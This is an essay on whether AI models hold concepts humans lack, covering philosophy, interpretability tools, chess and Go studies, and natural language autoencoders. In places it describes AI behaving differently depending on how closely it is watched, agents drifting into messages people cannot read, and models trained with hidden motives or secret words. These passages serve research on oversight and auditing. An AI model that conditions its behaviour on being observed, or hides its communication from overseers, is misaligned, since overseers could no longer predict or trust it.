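In *Nagel on Conceivability*, Edward (2009) reconstructs a related argument from Thomas Nagel's 1986 book *The View from Nowhere*. Nagel imagines people who permanently have the mental age of a nine-year-old. They know what it means for something to exist or to be true, but they could never grasp some truths. Other beings might be as far ahead of us as we are of these people. Those beings could presumably translate everything we said, while we could translate only part of what they said.

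Davidson considered a case in which we can translate Saturnian, and the Saturnians say they can translate Plutonian, which we can't. He replied that we would have to wonder whether we had understood the Saturnians correctly. That is less of a worry with a machine, because people can test its English on millions of sentences about things they can see for themselves. They can also run experiments on messages they can't read. If two AI systems did well at a task together but failed when researchers scrambled the messages between them, the messages must have carried something useful. Pierucci and colleagues cite a study in which AI agents developed their own code and performed a shared task almost perfectly, although people found the code hard to interpret.

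Davidson could say that a code isn't a language, since a speaker must have beliefs and intentions. That would be a fair reply to anyone who claimed that the agents were talking. But a system can group things in a way that affects its behaviour without stating anything, as a dog does when it treats the postman differently from the neighbours. If a concept need not belong to a language, an argument about languages can't show that untranslatable concepts are impossible.

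Edward thinks that Davidson can still accept Nagel's superior beings. He imagines a child who knows the rules of chess and sees a player resign. The winner shows on the board how they could have forced checkmate in four moves, but the child can't follow the explanation. Likewise, every sentence of the superior beings' language could have an English translation that we would never understand.

Mathematics is starting to provide real examples of this risk. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that about ten thousand cooperating AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. It also published a version of the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. People designed Lean, so every line of the proof has a definite meaning in human mathematics. A reader could still be in the position of the child at the chessboard. If so, the reader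 would lack the capacity rather than the concepts to understand the proof, and a better translation would not help.

### Locating and interpreting

Pierucci and colleagues argue for the possibility that Davidson doubted, at least on a small scale. They define three sets:

- *M* contains all the distinctions that a particular model represents and uses.
- *H* is the part of *M* that people can adequately relate to concepts they have. It includes, for example, the pattern that leads a model to refuse a harmful request.
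- *X* = *M* \ *H* is what remains of *M* when *H* is taken away. Pierucci and colleagues call its members xeno-representations.

This scheme leaves out human concepts that the model lacks. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) instead describes humans and machines as each having some concepts that the other lacks.

The definition of *X* leaves open whether people could acquire the missing concepts. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) separates machine concepts that people could learn, given effort and good explanations, from "alien concepts", which nobody could effectively translate into human terms. If a model had sorted animal limbs by whether their muscles brace one another before any biologist had the concept of a muscular hydrostat, the pattern would have belonged to *X* at first and moved into *H* once biologists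 formed the concept. Finding a member of *X* would therefore show that people lack a concept now, which is a much weaker claim than cognitive closure.

*A Mathematical Philosophy* also conjectures that AI systems built from neural networks have few or no alien concepts that are vital to their behaviour. It describes this as close to Deutsch's view that people are universal explainers. It gives no argument for the conjecture and invites others to prove or refute it. If the conjecture is false, interpretability research, which tries to explain what a network's internal patterns represent and do, may never explain much of what matters.

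Researchers might find a pattern and change it at will without knowing what it represents, so Pierucci and colleagues treat locating a pattern and interpreting it as separate tasks. For example, astronomers in 1967 picked up a radio pulse that repeated every 1.3 seconds. They could give the source a name and a position in the sky before anyone knew it was a spinning neutron star.

### Counting possible distinctions

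Pierucci and colleagues compare the number of distinctions a model could make with the number people could describe, to show that such patterns could exist. At any moment, a model's internal state is a list of numbers. They define a property as any way of dividing the possible states into those that have it and those that don't.

Suppose a system has only three states, A, B and C. A property can include or exclude each state, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 properties: none of the states, A alone, B alone, C alone, A and B, A and C, B and C, or all three. A system with *N* states has 2^*N* properties.

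This number grows extremely fast. Ten units that can each be on or off have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states and therefore 2^1,024 properties, a number with 309 digits. An alphabet of 30 characters allows about 5 × 10¹⁴⁷ texts of 100 characters. Even if each text described a different property, the texts would cover fewer than one property in 10¹⁶⁰.

If a system has infinitely many states, some of its properties have no finite description. The proof goes back to the mathematician Georg Cantor. Every description is a finite string of symbols, so we can put all the descriptions in a numbered list. We can also pick an endless series of different states, *s*₁, *s*₂, *s*₃ and so on. We then define a property that includes *s*₁ exactly when the first description leaves it out, *s*₂ exactly when the second description leaves it out, and so on. This property disagrees with every description on the list about at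 least one state, so none of them describes it. Real computers store numbers to a limited precision, so they have finitely many states. Pierucci and colleagues claim only that most properties of these computers would take impossibly long to describe.

The mathematics is correct, but we can learn very little about models from it. Ten light switches also have 1,024 states and 2^1,024 properties, and nobody thinks they have alien concepts. The same gap exists for a brain or a bucket of water. Nearly all these properties are arbitrary collections of states that don't affect what the system does. Yudkowsky's count of possible minds had the same weakness.

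A trained model fits in a finite file, and that file determines every distinction the model makes. Each distinction therefore has a finite description, even if it is only "the states for which this part of the program gives a result above 0.5". So a real model uses no properties that are impossible to describe, but people may lack a description short and familiar enough to understand.

Pierucci and colleagues accept that most of these properties are not representations, and they treat whether *X* has any members as a question for experiments.

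### Looking for a pattern without a name

Researchers can't search by name for a concept that humans lack, so Pierucci and colleagues suggest starting with the model's internal activity. A good candidate would be a pattern of activity that appears reliably across many prompts, and changing it would change the model's behaviour in a consistent way. Attempts to describe its meaning would give weak or conflicting answers, even though the pattern stayed the same.

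To test whether a pattern affects behaviour, researchers have to alter it themselves. Let *Z* be the strength of the pattern and *Y* some result they can measure, such as which tool the model chooses. The pattern matters if, for some change *δ*,

*P*(*Y* | do(*Z* = *z* + *δ*)) ≠ *P*(*Y* | do(*Z* = *z*))

Here "do" means that the researchers set the value of *Z* themselves instead of waiting for it to occur. Any large change might disrupt a network, so they should compare the result with the effects of equally large changes in random directions. They should also choose the candidate using one set of data and test it on another, because a search through thousands of patterns will turn up a few striking effects by luck.

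An obvious pattern can still fail this test. Hsieh and Lian studied how nine models handled Yami, a language spoken on an island off Taiwan. The models' internal activity grouped Yami with related languages and with others that have little training text. But Hsieh and Lian could not show that intervening on neurons that seemed specific to a language had more effect than intervening on random ones.

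Pierucci and colleagues imagine a pattern that would be hard to interpret. It responds to a deceptive promise, to music that seems about to end but continues, to an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, and to a late step that alters the result of a computer program. A person might label the pattern "an expectation that turns out to be wrong". Researchers could test the label by asking people to use it to predict which new examples would activate the pattern. If people often guessed wrong while the pattern kept responding consistently, the label would be incomplete. By contrast, we could perfectly describe a pattern that made the first and fifteenth words of a text more likely to contain the letter "a", even though it would seem pointless to us.

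Conflicting labels are weak evidence on their own, because a faulty tool could produce them by lumping unrelated things together. Pierucci and colleagues cite work by Menon and colleagues on a popular tool that splits a network's activity into separate features. Some of the features matched recognisable things in the input but had little effect on the network's computation, and the results depended heavily on how the researchers had set up the tool. A candidate for an untranslatable concept would be more convincing if several different tools found it and if it predicted the model's behaviour better than any description in ordinary words, though someone might still think of a good description later.

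No search of this kind has yet established that a model has a xeno-representation. Pierucci and colleagues think this may be because most researchers look for human concepts. They usually choose a category such as truth, refusal or deception, collect examples that people have labelled, and look for a matching pattern. Some methods find patterns without labels, but researchers still tend to judge the results by whether people can name them. Both approaches can therefore miss concepts that humans don't have.

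This is a good reason not to treat the many human concepts found so far as a fair sample of what models contain. Tools that put a model's activations into words have a similar limit, because they can report only what words can express. But a biased search is not evidence that models have concepts humans cannot translate. Language models learn mostly from human writing, so we should expect them to use human concepts a great deal, and Pierucci and colleagues agree.

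The bias matters for safety because evaluators also test models for dangers they can name, such as deception or power-seeking. A model's actions might depend partly on a distinction that matches none of the evaluators' categories, such as one that combines how closely people are watching with how uncertain the model is about the task. Evaluators could then measure its behaviour accurately and still misjudge what it would do in a new situation.

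### Does the world suggest the same concepts to every mind?

The number of concepts a machine shares with us may depend on the world as well as on the machine's training. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth has proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that the world is structured so that almost any kind of mind will arrive at much the same concepts. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but almost everything someone across the room might want to predict about it depends on a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure. Any mind with limited resources that had to predict how gases behave would benefit from finding those quantities.

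The hypothesis is more plausible for some concepts than for others. The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* divides concepts into three groups. It predicts that an advanced AI system will keep human-like concepts of everyday objects, because there may be no better way to tell dogs from other things than by the features people use. It describes alien concepts as very likely in physics and mathematics, where people keep replacing their own concepts with better ones. Our idea of matter, for example, has changed completely since ancient Greece, while our idea of a dog has changed little. The third group is concepts made for a particular purpose, such as "pawn", which nobody would invent without a game to use it in. An AI system with its own purposes might form many such concepts.

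Even if the hypothesis is true, people may not have found all the natural abstractions yet. They lived with hot and cold things for thousands of years before scientists clearly distinguished temperature from heat. A machine could find a natural abstraction before people do.

Some researchers have looked for convergence by comparing networks with one another. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that increasingly capable models come to represent reality in the same way, even if some learn from images and others from text. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's idea that the things we see are like shadows of a deeper reality. A photograph of a heron and the words "a heron by a lake" would be two shadows of the same bird. One test of the hypothesis checks whether two networks represent the same things as similar. For example, an image model might represent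 pictures of herons and storks in similar ways, and a language model might do the same with descriptions of the birds.

Later work found less agreement. Pierucci and colleagues report that Gröger, Wen and Brbić corrected the usual measures of similarity for model size, which can make two networks look more alike than they are. After the correction, the evidence that whole systems of representation were converging was much weaker, but the networks still tended to match in which things they placed closest together. Gröger, Wen and Brbić call this weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. It fits a picture in which models share many particular comparisons but organise them differently overall, as two people might agree about which towns are next to each other but draw maps of very different shapes.

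Networks and people also have similarities. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) replies to linguists who suspect that what language models learn is too alien to tell us anything about human language. It cites research that found unexpectedly close links between the design of transformers and theories of how people use working memory to process sentences. But these models learned from text that people wrote, so we should be least surprised to find human concepts in a machine in the area of language.

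### Human concepts in chess networks

Chess is a better test because a program can learn it without human examples. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned by playing against itself. In 2022, researchers from DeepMind and Google, working with the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, looked for human concepts inside it. They used probes, small statistical models trained to read specific information from a network's internal activity. The concepts came from Stockfish, another chess program, whose developers had written ideas such as king safety into its formula for scoring positions.

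The probes found many of these concepts. The researchers also calculated how much each piece contributed to AlphaZero's estimate of who was winning. The results were close to the values in beginners' books: nine for a queen, five for a rook, three for a bishop or knight and one for a pawn. AlphaZero was not trained on those books, so the rules of chess must make such values useful.

A probe that predicted Stockfish's overall score from AlphaZero's network was often furthest off when a player could capture a queen on the next move. Stockfish's formula ignores such captures because the program normally finds them by looking ahead, but AlphaZero's network seems to have taken them into account. The mismatch therefore came from a gap in the human-written formula, and any chess player can understand what the network was doing.

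These results support the natural abstraction hypothesis for part of what AlphaZero learned. They can't show how much else it learned, because the researchers chose most of the concepts in advance, and a probe for one concept, such as king safety, can't detect others.

A more recent study suggests that human concepts may be only one stage in a network's reasoning. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a transformer with 270 million adjustable numbers that plays at grandmaster level and processes each position in a series of layers. They could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85 per cent accuracy in the early layers, but with only 50 to 65 per cent accuracy in the deeper layers, which they describe as drifting towards "alien representations".

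The fall in accuracy shows that human concepts became harder to read, but it doesn't show that alien concepts replaced them. The last layers have to produce a move, and once the network has used the fact that a knight is on a strong square, it may no longer need to keep that fact in a readable form. To show that alien concepts had replaced human ones, researchers would have to find a stable pattern in the deeper layers, change it and see a consistent effect on the moves, and then fail to explain it to strong players.

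Lomasov and colleagues also tested the concepts on 240 positions from Chess960, a version of chess in which the back-row pieces start in a shuffled order. Recognition of six strategic concepts fell by 10 to 20 per cent, which they attribute to the network's reliance on memorised patterns. This may mean the network is less general than we hoped, but human experts also rely on memorised patterns, as the master in Chase and Simon's experiment did.

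### When machines agree with one another

Suppose ten separately trained networks all developed the same internal distinction. The distinction would probably not be an accident of training, but people might still have no concept for it. Pierucci and colleagues therefore treat whether models share a distinction and whether people understand it as separate questions.

Smell is a mild example. Researchers trained a neural network to arrange molecules on a map according to how they smell. The map also predicts how the smell receptors, brains and behaviour of distantly related animals respond, which is impressive evidence that very different systems share a structure. But many people find smells hard to name, and how hard depends a lot on the language they speak. A person's nose and brain may respond much as such a map predicts without the person having any words for its dimensions.

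Pierucci and colleagues describe another hypothesis, that features shared by separately trained networks are especially likely to match activity in human brains. If that is right, people are more likely to somehow represent a distinction when several models share it. They may still be unable to reason with it, just as most people can recognise a voice but can't say what distinguishes it from others.

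It is also hard to establish that two systems share a concept. *Intercepting the Kangaroo* (2026) proposes practising on invented languages. The experimenters construct two vocabularies with incompatible categories and give each to a language model, which plays a native speaker. A simple program questions both models and tries to translate between the vocabularies. Because the experimenters wrote the vocabularies, they can check every translation exactly, which nobody could do with a real alien. The method could expose false claims that two models share a concept, but it can't show what would happen with a concept beyond human understanding, since people invented all the categories.

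Machines may come to agree with one another in ways that make them harder for people to understand. Pierucci and colleagues describe an experiment by Lee, Cho and Kiela in which AI agents learned to communicate in human language and then received rewards only for success at a shared task. The messages remained useful to the agents but drifted from ordinary language unless the researchers added constraints to prevent it. Researchers have found in other experiments that agents that communicate can also become more alike in how they represent what they see. If developers train large groups of agents to cooperate, the agents could settle on certain distinctions because they help with coordination, whether or not any human can follow those distinctions.

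## Can people learn concepts that machines have found?

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), a preprint later published in the journal PNAS, describes a direct test of whether people can learn a machine's concepts. Researchers from Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, and taught them to four of the world's best players.

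### Finding a concept inside AlphaZero

Earlier researchers had mostly looked inside AlphaZero for concepts people already had. Schut and colleagues instead started from the program's choices. AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible moves and replies, so in any position they could compare the line of play it chose with lines it had searched and rejected. They assumed that some concept explained the choice, and that the network represented this concept as a direction in its internal activity.

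Suppose the activity consisted of only three numbers, (3, 1, 4) in the preferred line and (3, 1, 2) in a rejected one. Only the third number tells them apart, so the weights (0, 0, 1) would pick out the difference, giving the two lines scores of 4 and 2. In general, if *v* is the list of weights and *z* the network's activity, the concept's score is

*v* · *z* = *v*₁*z*₁ + *v*₂*z*₂ + *v*₃*z*₃ + …

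The researchers looked for weights that scored the preferred line at least as high as the rejected ones at every step. They also kept the weights' total size as small as possible, which leaves most of them at or near zero. They reversed the comparison for plans meant to prevent something.

The researchers tested the method on concepts that people had already named. In new positions, the weights for particular chess pieces ordered the examples correctly 99 per cent of the time, and those for concepts from the Stockfish program 76 per cent. Pushing the network's activity in the direction of a known strategic concept also helped it solve puzzles about that concept, so the network did use that direction.

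This procedure produced many directions, including familiar concepts and others that applied to only one position. To find the ones worth teaching, Schut and colleagues used an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero as a student. They trained it on some positions that exemplified a concept and tested it on others. They kept the concept only if this training helped the student more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games did, which removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

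To test the concepts for novelty, they then ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network. In the layer they used most, the network's activity varied in 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human ones. They tried to reconstruct each concept from the main directions in each set, and kept it only if the directions from AlphaZero's games always gave the closer match. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts.

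A concept that passes the novelty filter fits AlphaZero's games better than human games. A human may still have thought of it before, because a player can know an idea and rarely use it.

### Four grandmasters

The players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each studied three or four concepts over three phases, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. In the first phase, they chose a move in each position without help. In the second, they saw the same positions with AlphaZero's move and part of its calculations. In the third, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or a verbal explanation for any concept.

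| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

All four players improved, and their combined score rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. But the individual gains were only five, three, two and one puzzles. If the teaching had no effect and each player was equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would still improve one time in 16. The puzzles also differed between phases, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that their difficulty may have varied.

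The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. A grandmaster who sees a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions may learn only that the answer tends to be a quiet, surprising move, and start looking for such moves. That would raise their score without teaching them any particular concept. The researchers guarded against this with the student network by also training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games for comparison. A second group of grandmasters could have studied random positions too, though there are few players of this strength to recruit.

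The study counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. This is a reasonable standard, since the program is much stronger than any human, but another move might sometimes be just as good. The standard can also underestimate learning, because players in the third phase often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose a different one. The study didn't test whether the players won more games afterwards or still remembered the concepts a month later.

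### One concept learned and one missed

One grandmaster went from none out of four to two out of four on a concept that involved improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's. In one of the teaching positions, the grandmaster chose the natural move, which brought a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, provoking Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the good square. The pawn's advance slightly weakened Black's king. In one line AlphaZero calculated, White could therefore give up the queen for two lesser pieces and still stand better. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would have lost.

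The grandmaster called the bishop move "clever" after seeing the calculations. In the third phase, the grandmaster found one bishop move that forced a black rook into a passive position before White started play on the other side of the board, and another that discouraged an opponent's pawn advance.

Schut and colleagues point out that provoking a pawn weakness is an old idea in human chess. AlphaZero combined it in a new way with a queen sacrifice that most players would never consider. So the grandmaster seems to have learned when to use familiar concepts together, which is less dramatic than learning a concept made of entirely unfamiliar parts.

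One grandmaster failed to learn a concept that involved playing for space and active pieces while behind in material. In the first phase, the player chose AlphaZero's pawn move but missed a follow-up with the queen. In the third, AlphaZero again did not win back the material and instead advanced a pawn on the edge of the board. The grandmaster considered this move but rejected it because Black could reply with a rook move that kept the extra material. AlphaZero evaluated the rook as badly placed there and kept pushing the pawn.

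Schut and colleagues suggest that human players learn rules of thumb, such as bringing the king to safety early, that affect what they notice in a position. AlphaZero has no such habits. It also assumes a perfect opponent, doesn't get tired and has no reason to finish quickly. A person with ten minutes left on the clock might therefore understand one of its concepts and still sensibly prefer a simpler move.

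The study is good evidence that experts can learn something from a stronger machine through examples alone. It doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the filters kept only concepts that another network could learn from examples. The students were also among the best chess players alive, so they were unusually likely to succeed.

### Go after AlphaGo

Go players have been learning from machines over a much longer period, without a planned experiment. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Its 37th move in the second game astonished the commentators. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* argues that AlphaGo may have based the move on a general concept that people have still not worked out.

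Professional Go players changed how they played after seeing the moves Go programs made. For example, teachers had warned for generations against invading a corner very early in the game, because it strengthens the opponent's position outside the corner. Go programs played these early invasions, and professionals soon began playing them too.

In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a Go program to assess 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The players' moves became significantly better after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made more moves that were not in the records of earlier games, and these new moves became more closely associated with good play.

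This is a far larger sample than four grandmasters, and it comes from real games. But a move can be new to human Go and still be copied from a program. Sukwoong Choi and colleagues studied about 750,000 professional moves and found that play improved most in the early part of the game. Memorising a program's choices would help most there, because later positions rarely recur. A better test of understanding would be whether players do well in positions that are new to both them and the programs they train with. Shin and colleagues' measure also shares a weakness with the chess study. They judged the moves with a Go program, so playing more like a machine tends to count as playing better.

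### The case for new words

The grandmasters learned from examples, but chess players usually teach one another with words as well. A coach can say "fork" instead of describing how one piece attacks two others at once. John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people will need new words, or neologisms, to understand AI systems. They treat interpretability as a two-way communication problem, in which people have to learn machine concepts and convey their own concepts to machines.

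They think a successful word, such as "doomscrolling", is abstract enough to use often and specific enough to be informative. A word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one particular table would almost never apply, while "thing" applies to everything and so conveys very little. Similarly, a complete list of a network's calculations is too detailed to help anyone, and a remark such as "AlphaZero doesn't mind giving up material" is too vague to predict its next move.

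A new word may also keep researchers from assuming that a machine's concept matches a familiar human one. In 2017 OpenAI researchers found a single unit in a network that tracked whether a product review was positive or negative, and they called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would prefer a label such as "sentiment-M", where M stands for machine, as a reminder that what the unit tracks may differ from human ideas of sentiment in ways nobody has checked.

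They consider the objection that existing words are enough, because people can always describe a new concept at greater length. They accept that this may be possible but say it would be hopelessly cumbersome, like having to describe a house every time you wanted to mention one. A short word can also combine with others, as in "houseboat" and "courthouse". This is a good argument that new words are convenient, which matters a lot because people can hold only a few chunks in mind. But if a long description could convey the same concept, the new word doesn't let anyone understand something they couldn't have understood before.

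Another objection is that humans and machines will come to share the same concepts as models improve. The reply is that models seemed to become more human-like as they approached human ability, but will probably become less so once they surpass it. AlphaGo's 37th move fits this reply, but professionals later adopted moves from Go programs, which suggests that people can learn some of what machines find.

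Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim acknowledge that naming a concept is only a start. They borrow an idea from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who thought that people learn best when a task is just beyond what they can do alone but possible with help. If a concept is far beyond that range, a person could learn the word for it without understanding it, just as a toddler could repeat "quark" without learning any physics.

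### Teaching a model a new word

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues then tested how well a language model could learn new words. A model converts each token it reads into a list of numbers called an embedding, which is its starting point for working out what the token means in context. They added one new token to Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google model, and trained only that token's embedding, leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

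To create a word for "in a single sentence", researchers took ordinary questions and added "Give me a ~ answer", with the new word in place of the "~". They paired each question with a one-sentence answer and with one of the model's usual long answers. The new word started with the embedding of an unrelated word, such as "accurate", and training adjusted that embedding to make the short answers more likely. The model never received a definition of the word.

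They then asked the model what the word meant, either by requesting synonyms or by asking it 12 questions, and another model condensed its answers to the questions into a single description. A model could easily make up such a description, so they used a test they call "plug-in evaluation". They replaced the new word in the request with the synonym or description and measured whether the answers changed in the same way.

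The table shows their results for seven concepts, on a scale where 0 is the model's usual behaviour and 100 is the behaviour in the training examples.

| Concept | New word | Model's description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36 | 39 | 24 |
| Short answers | 105 | 110 | 58 |
| Single-sentence answers | 98 | 98 | 86 |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103 | 32 | 5 |
| Flattery | 103 | 100 | 33 |
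| Refusals | 95 | 76 | 44 |
| Wrong answers | 103 | 127 | 24 |

The new words worked very well, except for long answers. For example, the single-sentence word cut the average answer from 42.9 sentences to about two. The descriptions worked nearly as well on average, which is surprising because the model had seen only examples.

In an early experiment, Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for the single-sentence word. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. One such answer, to a request for a tiramisu recipe, listed mascarpone, coffee and ladyfingers, and added "Repeat." The word also shortened the median answer from Gemini-2.5-Flash, a larger Google model, from 37 sentences to four. Hewitt and colleagues call such a word a "machine-only synonym" because it has the same effect on models as the original word, but people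 see no apparent connection between the two. In *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a summary of the work, Hewitt adds that asking Gemma directly for a single sentence doesn't produce the same terse tone.

The oddness of a request like "give me a lack answer" can't fully explain why the reply gets shorter, because "record", another of the synonyms Gemma suggested, had no effect on length. It's less clear that "lack" is a machine-only synonym. The researchers relied on their own sense of what the word means, and some people might guess that a "lack answer" would have a lot missing from it. Asking a hundred people whether the phrase meant a long answer or a short one would have settled this.

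### Control without understanding

Neologism learning gives people a convenient way to control a model, and the new words also combine fairly well. Hewitt and colleagues trained three together, one for short answers, one for answers containing many numbers, and one for answers to which Gemini assigned a higher probability than it did to a reference answer. The last is the closest of the three to a machine's own concept, since people don't have a ready sense of which sentences Gemini assigns a high probability. Gemma produced such answers 67 per cent of the time when the request used the new word, compared with 28 per cent when it included five examples instead. For short answers, though, examples worked better, with 92 per cent against 74 for the new word.

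But the experiments don't show that anyone learned which answers Gemini assigns a high probability. A user could type the new word and get the intended result without being able to recognise such an answer. The other concepts, such as flattery and brevity, were already human ones, so those experiments taught human concepts to a machine. The grandmaster study is better evidence about whether people can learn concepts from machines.

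The substitution test also measures only whether two requests have similar effects. The description for the wrong-answer word told the model, among other things, to reply with random words or strings of characters. This description scored 127, so it produced answers that were even more wrong than the training examples. But random characters are a very specific way of being wrong, and someone who read the description might get a poor idea of what the examples were like. To test human understanding, researchers could show people the description and ask them to pick out new answers that fit the concept.

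### Turning a model's activity into text

Researchers have also built tools that describe a model's internal activity in words without first choosing a concept to look for. Anthropic introduced one, the natural language autoencoder, in May 2026 (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). It uses two copies of the model. The verbaliser takes an activation, the list of numbers that represents the model's state at one point in a text, and turns it into a few short passages of English. The reconstructor reads only the English and tries to reproduce the original numbers, and the researchers compare the result with the original.

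Training rewards the verbaliser when the reconstruction is close. The usual score is

1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean)

A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 is perfect. The researchers first trained both copies on Claude's summaries of the text, which gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

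The philosophers Šekrst and Geld (2026) object in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a good reconstruction shows only that the text contains enough information to identify the activation. A postcode can identify a street without describing the houses on it. Likewise, a description might let the reconstructor find the right activation but be wrong about what that activation does in the model.

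The descriptions can be wrong. One quoted a line about "my white jacket" that appeared nowhere in the text the model was reading. Anyone can catch that error by checking the text, but a false claim about the model's reasoning is much harder to catch. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur across several descriptions and test them by other methods.

In one test, the researchers took the couplet about the carrot and the rabbit, edited the description to mention a mouse instead of a rabbit, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to the model's activity. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. In another, they changed a description to say that even numbers brought a penalty instead of a reward, and the model gave odd numbers much more often. Šekrst and Geld accept that such results show a causal link, but point out that they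 don't settle whether the altered state is a belief, a record of the instructions or something else.

Tests with known answers show more clearly what the descriptions are good for. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) used Qwen3-8B, a small open model that was poor at reporting when a passage was written or its author's native language. It usually did better when they gave it descriptions of its own activations instead of the passage. The activations therefore contained information that the model had trouble reporting when asked directly.

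They also found evidence for Šekrst and Geld's concern. All their test scores rose early in training, but some then fell while the reconstructions kept improving, so better reconstructions no longer meant more useful descriptions. One of the scores that fell measured whether descriptions mentioned a plausible method for solving a mathematics problem. Neither longer training nor improvements to the method made the descriptions better at revealing whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, perhaps because the activations contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint.

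The descriptions are still useful for generating ideas to test. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an automated auditor tried to discover a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. Without access to the relevant training data, it succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time with the autoencoders and less than 3 per cent without them. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) used the method to compare ordinary models with versions trained to hide a secret word, and recovered most of the words.

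Another Anthropic tool, the Jacobian lens, produces a list of words rather than sentences. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the paper that introduced it, asks how a small change in the model's activity at one point would affect the words it produces then or later. The researchers average this effect over a thousand prompts, to separate a general readiness to mention something from its role in one particular text. If *h* is the activity, *J* the average effect of changing it on the model's final layer, and *W* the step that turns the final layer into a score for each token, then, apart from some rescaling,

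scores = *W* × *J* × *h*

The highest-scoring tokens are the ones the activity most disposes the model to produce. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, for example, these tokens included "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the request nor the answer. The researchers check such readings by changing the activity and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes to match. The method may not suit every model, since *J-Lens a Failed Replication on GPT-2* reports that it did worse than an older technique at almost every layer of two small models from 2019.

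### Concepts without words

Both tools would have trouble with a concept that has no verbal equivalent. The Jacobian lens, in its basic form, can only rank tokens in the model's vocabulary. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) tests a way to read out concepts that take several tokens to write, but these still have names. If a concept had no name, the lens might list a few loosely related words, and a researcher could easily mistake them for a vague version of something familiar.

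If the concept didn't make any words more likely, the lens would miss it. The lens could miss a lot, because the researchers found that a model can still write fluently and make many automatic inferences when they suppress the activity the lens detects. *J-Space*, an explanation of the work, describes an experiment in which changing this activity led Claude to answer "Victor Hugo" to a question about a Spanish passage. Claude still continued the passage in good Spanish, so its automatic use of the language didn't depend on the activity the lens detects.

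A natural language autoencoder can use whole sentences to describe a concept that has no name. If the description failed, the reconstruction should get worse, which would at least warn researchers of a problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues list activity that can't be put into words as a possible limitation. The part of an activation that current reconstructions miss may be largely noise, dull details and mistakes by the reconstructor, so its size doesn't measure how much alien thought a model contains. Researchers could look for xeno-representations by subtracting each reconstruction from the original activation and searching the remainder for patterns that recur and affect behaviour.

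The text could also become a private code. The reconstruction score doesn't require words to keep their usual meanings, so the two copies could come to use an ordinary phrase for something no human reader would guess, much as "lack" worked as a request for brevity. The researchers discourage this by penalising the verbaliser for drifting too far from its original style, and they haven't found it to be a significant problem so far. One way to check is to reword a description faithfully, which should do little harm to the reconstruction if the ordinary meaning carries the information.

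When researchers can't describe a pattern in words, they could still try teaching it by example, as Schut and colleagues did with chess. They could show people texts that strongly activate the pattern alongside texts that don't, ask them to guess which are which, tell them after each guess whether they were right, and then test them on new texts. A comparison group could practise with a random pattern, to rule out general improvement at the task. People who did well on the new texts would have started to learn the concept, even if they couldn't yet explain it, and could then give it a name.

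## Can a less capable mind predict a more capable one?

Four of the world's best chess players chose AlphaZero's move in only 13 of 52 puzzles before they saw its analysis. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, thought people would have similar trouble predicting any mind much smarter than their own.

### Vinge's argument

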